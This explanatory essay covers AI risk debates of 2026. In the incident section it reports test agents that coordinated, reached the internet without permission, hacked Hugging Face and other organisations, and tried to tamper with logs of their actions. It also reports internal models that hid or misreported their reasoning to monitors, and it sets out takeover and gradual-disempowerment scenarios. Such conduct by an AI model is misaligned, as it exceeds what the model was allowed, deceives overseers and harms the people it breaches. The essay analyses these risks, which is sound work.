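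Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it is possible to build AI safely and says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks countries would probably have to slow down together, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed.

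Nobody has shown that alignment is impossible, so an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily mean that people lose control. But a company that started one today would be relying on oversight methods that its own researchers consider unfinished.

### The agents that got out

The 2026 incidents began with tests of how well AI can hack. In July, OpenAI gave such tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

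Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says they hacked into three organisations. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, examined the OpenAI case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

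The panel's most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Companies can fix poor security with known methods, but they have no comparable fix for training that produces the wrong goals.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI. A stronger barrier helps until an agent gets past it, and then someone has to detect the breach.

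The official response is still at an early stage. In October, Euronews reported that the European Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip into January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

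Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, regulators could have little power over AI when its developers know least about what it will do.

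### Staff fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article from the news site Axios, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because these had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

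Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't check them. But the same sources said the models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. If the accounts are accurate, serious problems of control have appeared before superintelligence, while progress was fast but not clearly self-reinforcing. They also weaken the hope that slow progress will let people correct every mistake, because people can't correct mistakes they don't see.

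### What a recoverable failure says about a final one

Whether the summer's incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. They would hardly qualify under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has shown, extremely costly. They look like deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. They come much closer to loss of control as the European code words it, since the companies briefly failed to direct their models reliably.

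The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes do things their developers have forbidden and that barriers can fail, but poor evidence about whether people could stop a system that was much better at avoiding those barriers. The UN panel likewise said that halting the OpenAI incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The Singapore paper describes research on AI's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown as evidence about separate components, which does not show that current systems could cause a complete loss of control.

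A failure would become final only if the system kept people from recovering. Chan and colleagues suggest that more capable agents might keep running outside their developer's computers, in networks that are hard to shut down. A system could also stay hidden until it was too powerful to stop, or become so important to daily life that switching it off would be a catastrophe. The agents' attempt to tamper with their records is worrying because it is a form of concealment, but it falls far short of staying hidden long enough to become too powerful to stop.

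A run of successful recoveries should give people only limited reassurance. If each incident had a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, people would still recover from twenty in a row about 12% of the time. The chance of permanent loss may also rise as AI improves. Recoverable failures are most useful for showing developers what to fix, as near misses do in aviation, if companies report them and act on what they find.

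Speed and control can combine in four ways, and each has a plausible case:

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady growth in ability** | Agents keep breaking rules in tests, but developers find the cause each time and fix it before training a more capable model. | Over fifteen years, countries let AI run their power grids, banks and armies. A shared fault then appears, and nobody can switch the systems off without causing a catastrophe. |
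| **Sudden growth in ability** | AI makes five years of progress in one. Its developers stop at limits agreed in advance, and the systems accept inspection and correction before the work resumes. | Automated researchers pass a hidden fault on to their successors. By the time people discover it, copies are running on computers around the world that nobody can find or shut down. |

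## How does gradual societal harm differ from a sudden loss of control?

In a sudden loss of control, an AI system far beyond human ability stops accepting correction, and people have little or no time to respond. Gradual harm comes from companies, governments and individuals using AI in ordinary ways, often with the results they wanted. Some researchers think it could leave people unable to control their own societies, even without an intelligence explosion or an AI system that turns against its makers. Some of the weak steps in their argument resemble those in the argument for a Singularity.

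### Harm, collapse and disempowerment

AI can harm society in three ways that people often confuse. First, it already does some harm, for example when criminals use it to fake a relative's voice and steal money. Banks, courts and the police can still deal with such cases, even if they sometimes do it badly. Second, harms could accumulate until these institutions stop working. Third, in gradual disempowerment, the institutions may work better than ever. Crime could fall and the economy could grow while people have less and less influence over what the institutions and the economy are for.

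Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others. A thousand cases of voice fraud prove that AI does harm, but we learn little from them about whether the courts are close to failing, and nothing about whether they will still need human judges.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, similarly distinguishes harm to one person from structural harm. Taking an AI's advice doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, but it does if the advice leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. Such cases could add up to structural harm if teams of people and AI won business by working faster, even though their work fitted human values less well than work people did alone.

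### How institutions could stop needing people

The fullest account of gradual disempowerment is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The idea has since reached mainstream news. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". In outline, the argument runs:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work, taxes and cooperation.
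2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people in almost every role.
3. Companies and countries that replace people with AI outcompete those that do not.
4. The institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
5. As each institution drifts away from human interests, it becomes a weaker check on the others.
6. People end up unable to direct resources or influence events, and might eventually struggle to feed themselves.

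Elections are an obvious way for people to influence society, but society's dependence on human work is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, said on the careers charity 80,000 Hours' podcast in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of the results, which gives them a good deal of influence even when nobody asks their opinion.

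Governments also depend on people in other ways. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats the communities they come from risks a coup. A government with automated forces would have much less to fear. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. The spread of harmful ideas has always been limited, because an ideology that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect he describes as rejecting violence and sex. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

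Institutions normally correct each other, since governments regulate companies and a critical public restrains governments. But they can also do harm through the same connections, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Even a well-meant fix can make things worse by shifting the burden from one institution to another. If wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income instead, this solves an economic problem but makes people more dependent on the government.

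### A state that no longer taxes wages

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital, such as profits and rent. The government taxes both at 30%. AI then triples national income while wages fall to 15. The tax rate stays the same. The government still keeps 30 for its ordinary spending and pays the rest to workers as a basic income.

| | Before | After |
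|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Workers' income after tax and benefits | 42 | 70.5 |

Workers have about two-thirds more to spend, so this is a success by most ordinary measures. But 85% of their income is now a payment that the government can cut. Before the change, a general strike would have cost the government at least 60% of its revenue, and afterwards it would cost 5%. A single company that earned a third of the capital income would pay over six times as much tax as all the workers together, so ministers would have good reason to give it priority. The government would also lose no revenue by letting schools decline, since it no longer relies on taxes from educated workers.

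The paper would call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The example shows how relative disempowerment could happen, but it doesn't show that absolute disempowerment would follow, because a government with a revenue of 90 can easily afford to feed everyone.

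Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money and therefore depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, but their citizens lack political power, which makes them a better example of relative disempowerment than the paper suggests. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. This suggests that a country can live on income from something other than work and stay democratic if its institutions are strong beforehand. It also supports the paper's advice to tax AI use early, while governments still have a reason to.

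American politicians and business people proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, the small chunk of text that AI companies bill by. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge, with the money reserved for displaced workers, and Dario Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. A country that imports its AI, as the United Kingdom largely does, has the added problem that much of the profit goes to foreign owners.

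These taxes would give people income without restoring their power to withhold something the state needs. Duvenaud fears that citizens who live on state payments would become something like full-time activists, with each group campaigning for a bigger share. Governments might then find it convenient to limit everyone's influence.

### How separate harms could combine

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to catastrophe, called accumulative risk. Smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In decisive risk, the more familiar kind, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence causes human extinction or a decline from which people never recover.

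Harms that are manageable one at a time can become unmanageable together. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and five problems each cause 3 units a year. The society could repair the damage from any one of them, but together they cause 15 units, so 5 go unrepaired each year. After ten years the backlog is 50. If institutions fail at 60, a shock that adds 20 units would now make them fail, although the society could have repaired the same damage in two years before the problems began. The real process could be worse, because some damage, such as lost trust, also reduces a society's ability to make repairs.

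Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Faked media have made public debate nearly impossible, AI surveillance has become routine, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices have become entry points for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't organise a joint response because each is struggling with its crises and broken infrastructure. The distrust that faked media created makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

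The scenario doesn't fit the theory very well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough once institutions are fragile, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better illustration would use a modest shock and show why a healthy society would have survived it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and that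 better monitoring could reveal when systems are close to failing. But the paper doesn't identify the critical thresholds, so for now nobody could tell a society on the edge of collapse from one with a lot of ordinary problems.

### Pursuing what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano described a slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He noted that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI lets people try vastly more strategies, so it should widen the gap between what they can measure and what they care about.

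Suppose a city uses AI to reduce reported burglaries. At first it recommends better street lighting, and burglaries fall. Later it finds that a longer reporting form also lowers the number, because victims give up halfway. Officials notice and start surveying residents instead, and the AI learns which news stories make residents feel safe. Each correction works for a while, but the system gets better at satisfying the measure, and eventually the officials need AI to test whether their checks still work.

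Christiano thought the same could happen to companies, investors and legislatures. An investor might own a growing fortune on paper while skilled advisers made it seem that the money was achieving something. He wrote that "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

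Christiano's argument differs from the account by Kulveit and colleagues because it begins with a failure of alignment, in which AI systems pursue a stand-in for what people want. Societies have long had misleading targets. Schools teach to the test and companies massage their quarterly results, but people have usually noticed the worst cases and changed the rules. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if AI's ability to exploit such measures grows faster than people's ability to improve them with AI's help.

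The slow failure could also end quickly. In the second half of the essay, some AI systems learn to seek influence, and they behave well because that is the best way to get it. Once people depend on these systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once, a war or natural disaster could set off the final breakdown. Duvenaud likewise thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military is automated, followed by a coup or another fast loss of power.

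### Comparing gradual harm with the Singularity

| | Singularity | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | AI improves itself until it far surpasses people | Many separate harms weaken institutions until a shock breaks them | AI replaces the people on whom companies, states and cultures depended |
| **Need for a hostile or misaligned system** | Usually, though people might also hand over control | None; criminals, careless companies and faulty software are enough | Disputed |
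| **Speed** | Days to a few years | Years of build-up, then a rapid collapse | Years or decades, possibly with a sudden end |
| **Visibility** | Possibly hidden until very late, then obvious | People see each harm but not how close the system is to failing | Prosperity can hide it, and there may be no clear turning point |
| **Reversibility** | Very low if the system resists correction | High for single harms, low after a collapse | High at first, then lower as people lose skills and bargaining power |
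| **Kind of evidence** | The pace of AI research, and tests of whether AI resists or evades control | Incident records, and studies of how failures spread | Where income and taxes come from, and who really makes decisions |
| **Who could act** | A few AI companies and powerful governments | Regulators in many fields who share what they know | Voters, unions, legislatures, and countries acting together |
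| **What would help** | Alignment research, limits on automated AI research, and reliable ways to stop it | Sturdier infrastructure, and monitoring of combined harms | Wider ownership of AI, human authority over key decisions, and agreements between countries |

The differences matter for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators that watch for combined harms, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream of the AI developers, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their needs. A company can test a model for signs of deception before releasing it, but no test of a single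 model would reveal that a country's tax base was moving away from wages.

The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require AI that can replace people at nearly everything. The bottlenecks that lead Narayanan and Krier to doubt a rapid transformation would therefore also protect people from gradual disempowerment. If some essential tasks still need a person, the people who can do them keep their bargaining power.

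Wages might give little warning that the last of those tasks were disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more work, then collapse before automation is complete. In that model, rising pay would be good news for years, but it wouldn't show that people would still have bargaining power at the end.

### Would people notice and vote or bargain their way out?

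In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the slow scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes the harm worse, but Jedlička thinks they neglect feedback that would counteract it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. Workers have organised against new technologies before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

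Countries would probably respond differently, too. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party controls its economy more tightly. Jedlička therefore expects many different paths instead of one global decline. The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden social upheaval caused by people's expectation of superhuman AI. It could happen even if the AI never arrives.

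Jedlička is right that a scenario without serious opposition is incomplete. Local protests helped to cancel American data centres in 2026. But as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Workers won the vote and better conditions over the following century partly because factories and armies needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues use this history to explain why governments became more responsive. That history is a reason to expect people to resist, but not to expect them to succeed once employers and armies no longer need them.

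Votes might give people influence for longer than strikes do. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they turn out at elections. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and whom the state still needs. Nobody has seen how much influence votes give people when almost the whole population does little paid work.

According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people could keep their votes while real power moved to automated processes that those votes didn't affect. An institution that treats human judgement as a slow and expensive step has a reason to remove it, even if nobody intends to weaken democracy. A minister might still sign every decision without understanding the AI analysis behind it. The paper goes too far in making this the main cause of disempowerment, since lost wages and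 automated armies could contribute as much, but it explains why continued elections would be weak evidence that people were in charge.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the slow pace of gradual harm protects people. He expects them to understand the problem much better once it begins and to have powerful AI to help them solve it, so most of the work can wait. In a sudden takeover, it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

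But waiting is risky because people's power to act may shrink as the evidence grows. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The best time to act is after the signs become clear and before people depend too heavily on AI, but no one knows how long that period would last or whether it would exist.

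Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the danger, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes. They admit that restrictions on AI would mostly delay the danger. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that restrains AI alone may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Would aligned AI warn and represent people?

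If AI did what people wanted and told them the truth, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them do something about it. Davidson thinks this would probably be enough for at least those in charge to keep their influence. There are only a few leading AI companies and countries, so perhaps dozens of people would have to agree. With superintelligent advisers, they seem unlikely to all keep competing until they had lost everything.

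Davidson also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for as long as gradual disempowerment seems to require. Badly misaligned AI would seek power, which is the familiar takeover danger, while well-aligned AI would look after people. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI stays between the two for years, but in that time millions of fast AI researchers could be working to improve its alignment.

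Duvenaud accepts that good advice from aligned AI is the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it may not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as Europe's governments did before the First World War. Governments may also not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, because it could organise an effective protest against the government as easily as a harmless one. Officials might keep fully loyal AI for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

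Competition can also push people to act against their own preferences, even when their AI serves them perfectly. In another of Duvenaud's examples, video-makers would rather produce something educational, but clickbait gets more views, and giving each of them an honest AI assistant wouldn't change that. Corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would certainly help, but video-makers who could correct their assistants at any time would still have to choose between clickbait and losing their audience. One contributor to *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, claims instead that corrigible AI would solve the problem.

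Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In a reply below Davidson's post, Kulveit wrote that the danger remains if AI does what its developer wants and approves, which is roughly what many people mean by "aligned". The outcome then depends on whom a government's AI obeys. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they don't control. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and Kulveit's account doesn't fully explain that.

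People might also come to depend too much on advice that is usually good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a person's reliance on AI advice changes over time. The model makes it possible to prove, under stated assumptions, when confining an AI to a restricted role is safe. For example, if a minister follows AI advice in 20% of decisions and that share rises by ten percentage points after each successful year, then after eight successful years the AI in effect makes all the decisions, even though it could only ever answer questions. Only studies of real users could show how fast reliance grows.

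Davidson then made the best case he could against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. People might prefer AI that flatters them, companies would sell it to them, and only a minority would believe the warnings. Countries might fail to agree because each would refuse to let another country's AI inspect its own AI, for fear of giving away secrets. He still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

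### Is it a catastrophe or ordinary political conflict?

Davidson's main objection is that a few people are likely to end up with too much power, rather than all of humanity losing it. If AI systems don't own property, all the income they produce goes to the people who own them. In the worked example, the national income of 300 still belongs to people, even if very few of them own most of it. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

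Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, so people who live entirely off investments or taxes need the state more than workers, who can still earn a wage if they lose their savings. Owners can also fall behind when an economy changes quickly, as England's landed aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution. And income collected in someone's name isn't always theirs to use. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects revenue the king no longer controls.

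A commenter argued that British kings lost their power more through a violent takeover followed by surrender than through slow, peaceful change. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and subsequent monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. This is a fair objection to the example, but it leaves open whether the owners of AI could lose control in some other way.

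Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, because people are often selfish and mistaken, and a well-aligned AI might govern more wisely. Whether handing over decisions counts as disempowerment depends partly on whether people could take them back. For example, a patient gives up control to a surgeon during an operation, but can choose another surgeon next time.

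In its early stages, gradual disempowerment would look much like ordinary politics, with arguments over wages, taxes and who owns what. Christiano similarly conceded in 2019 that, in the short term, the forces taking control from people would resemble corporate lobbying. The difference would be whether the losers could recover. A party that loses an election can win the next one, and a defeated union can strike again, because the winners still need voters and workers. If AI ended that need, a single defeat could become permanent.

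A small group that permanently ruled everyone else through obedient AI would be a catastrophe for most people, but some people would still control the machines. To show that everyone would lose control, Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain how the owners and rulers would lose it, and that is the least developed part of their case. Everyone else would be in danger even if the owners and rulers kept control, because most people don't have a large share in an AI company or command an army, and their influence depends mainly on their work and their votes.

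## What do the nearer-term dangers look like so far?

By late 2026, AI had caused some harm, but much less than the worst forecasts predicted. Young people were having more trouble getting hired in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but there was no mass unemployment. AI could out-argue champion debaters, yet a chatbot that quietly pushed a political view for eight weeks changed hardly any minds. Automated decisions had already been unfair to some people. Most of what critics fear about concentrated wealth and power was still a forecast.

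### Half of all jobs

After rejecting the Singularity in 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin described job loss as "a very real and substantive threat" from AI. They cited reports that automation could eliminate up to 50% of jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden over the next few decades. They acknowledged the usual objection that new technology has always created jobs to replace the old ones, but argued that AI affects so many parts of the economy that displaced workers may find no safe occupation to move to.

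If "a few decades" means thirty years and the jobs disappear at an even rate, about one job in six should have gone by now. Economists see no loss on anything like that scale. This doesn't refute the forecast, because "up to 50%" is a ceiling, the losses could come late, and new jobs could make up for the old ones. But the forecast is hard to test, because a claim about what "could" happen over an unspecified number of decades can't be proved wrong for a very long time.

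Comparing the jobs that AI can do with the jobs it can't is more informative. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose book with Andrew McAfee was one of Dubhashi and Lappin's main sources, has since helped make that comparison.

### Fewer first jobs in the United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up. Then they compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

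Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%. A large loss for one group can easily go unnoticed in a total like this, and people aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample. Growth in less exposed occupations also offset most of their losses in exposed ones, so their overall employment fell by only about 2%. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where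 people mostly use it as a helper.

It is much harder to say whether AI caused the gap, and the three economists don't claim that it did. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation for an earlier version of the figures flawed. Rising interest rates may instead have hurt the same occupations, since American rates began to climb in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. But when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate barely changed. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

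Differences in education are a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and when the economists allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disruption to their studies during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates, or outside them if there is some other cause.

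The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a national census survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 19% figure therefore can't be applied to young Americans in general. Still, the basic pattern probably isn't limited to one payroll company's data. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

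### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, makes two comparisons, the first between occupations. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

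The second comparison, between firms, found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and the rest. This is compatible with 75,000 fewer hires because fewer permanent contracts were ending too. Suppose a firm used to hire 20 people a year and lose 20, and now hires 12 and loses 12. It has as many employees as before, but eight people it would once have hired are still looking for work.

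Canada's results look more reassuring. In November 2026, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported on a new Statistics Canada study. Head Topics also reported that hiring of young people had fallen even in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would explain a decline across all jobs better than AI would, although a general slump could still hide a smaller AI effect.

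The age of the workers probably explains some of the difference from the American results. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that Canada's youth employment problem was concentrated among teenagers, with unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds above 20% by mid-2026. Many young Canadians work as cashiers or stack shelves, and vacancies for such jobs have fallen faster than other vacancies, although a language model can't stack shelves. The American study looked at people in their early twenties, over half of whom had worked in the more exposed occupations, and its payroll sample contained too few shops and restaurants.

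Canadian data also show signs of the American pattern. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an earlier Statistics Canada study, found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew regardless of exposure to AI, but grew less for younger workers. Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations had more difficulty finding work than before. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. Workers in both groups lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. The Bank's researchers called these early signals and did not claim that AI alone was responsible.

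In all three countries, then, any effect shows up in hiring before it shows up in dismissals. For young people trying to enter exposed occupations, this danger is probably already present, and in the United States it is growing. The loss of half of all jobs is still a forecast. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded in June that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms still used AI only modestly. Genre and Parpais analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but mainly in support functions. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, which is far smaller than a 50% loss, and they may know their own plans better than outside forecasters do.

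Failing to get a first job is a harm in itself, since someone can lose years of experience and income. It could also be a step towards the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people have little bargaining power when employers don't need them. If firms stop training beginners, they could also be short of experienced people in fifteen years who can tell when an AI system has made a mistake. But experienced workers have kept their jobs so far, so the evidence doesn't yet show a general loss of bargaining power.

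### A persuasive machine that seldom gets to persuade

AI could also weaken people's votes by changing what they believe. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI has become. People rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

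The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. After the debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies, it still beat them by about 4 points.

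AI won largely because it could write more, and faster. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims in a conversation changed more minds. It made little difference whether the claims were accurate, and the people hearing them mostly couldn't tell.

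AI could also persuade people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person, and AI raised about 21 pence more.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

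These participants had agreed to spend about a quarter of an hour in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion on 3,160 American voters recruited to use a chatbot for their own ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

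The covert version moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers did detect a small effect on a broader three-question scale. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The chatbot had fewer opportunities to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that nearly everyone with the covert version would hear about it, but after five weeks only a third had. They added suggested topics and an economics news story to the app, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

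Rarity only partly explains the small average effect. The researchers estimated that the effect on people who did receive a covert argument was about twice the average, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

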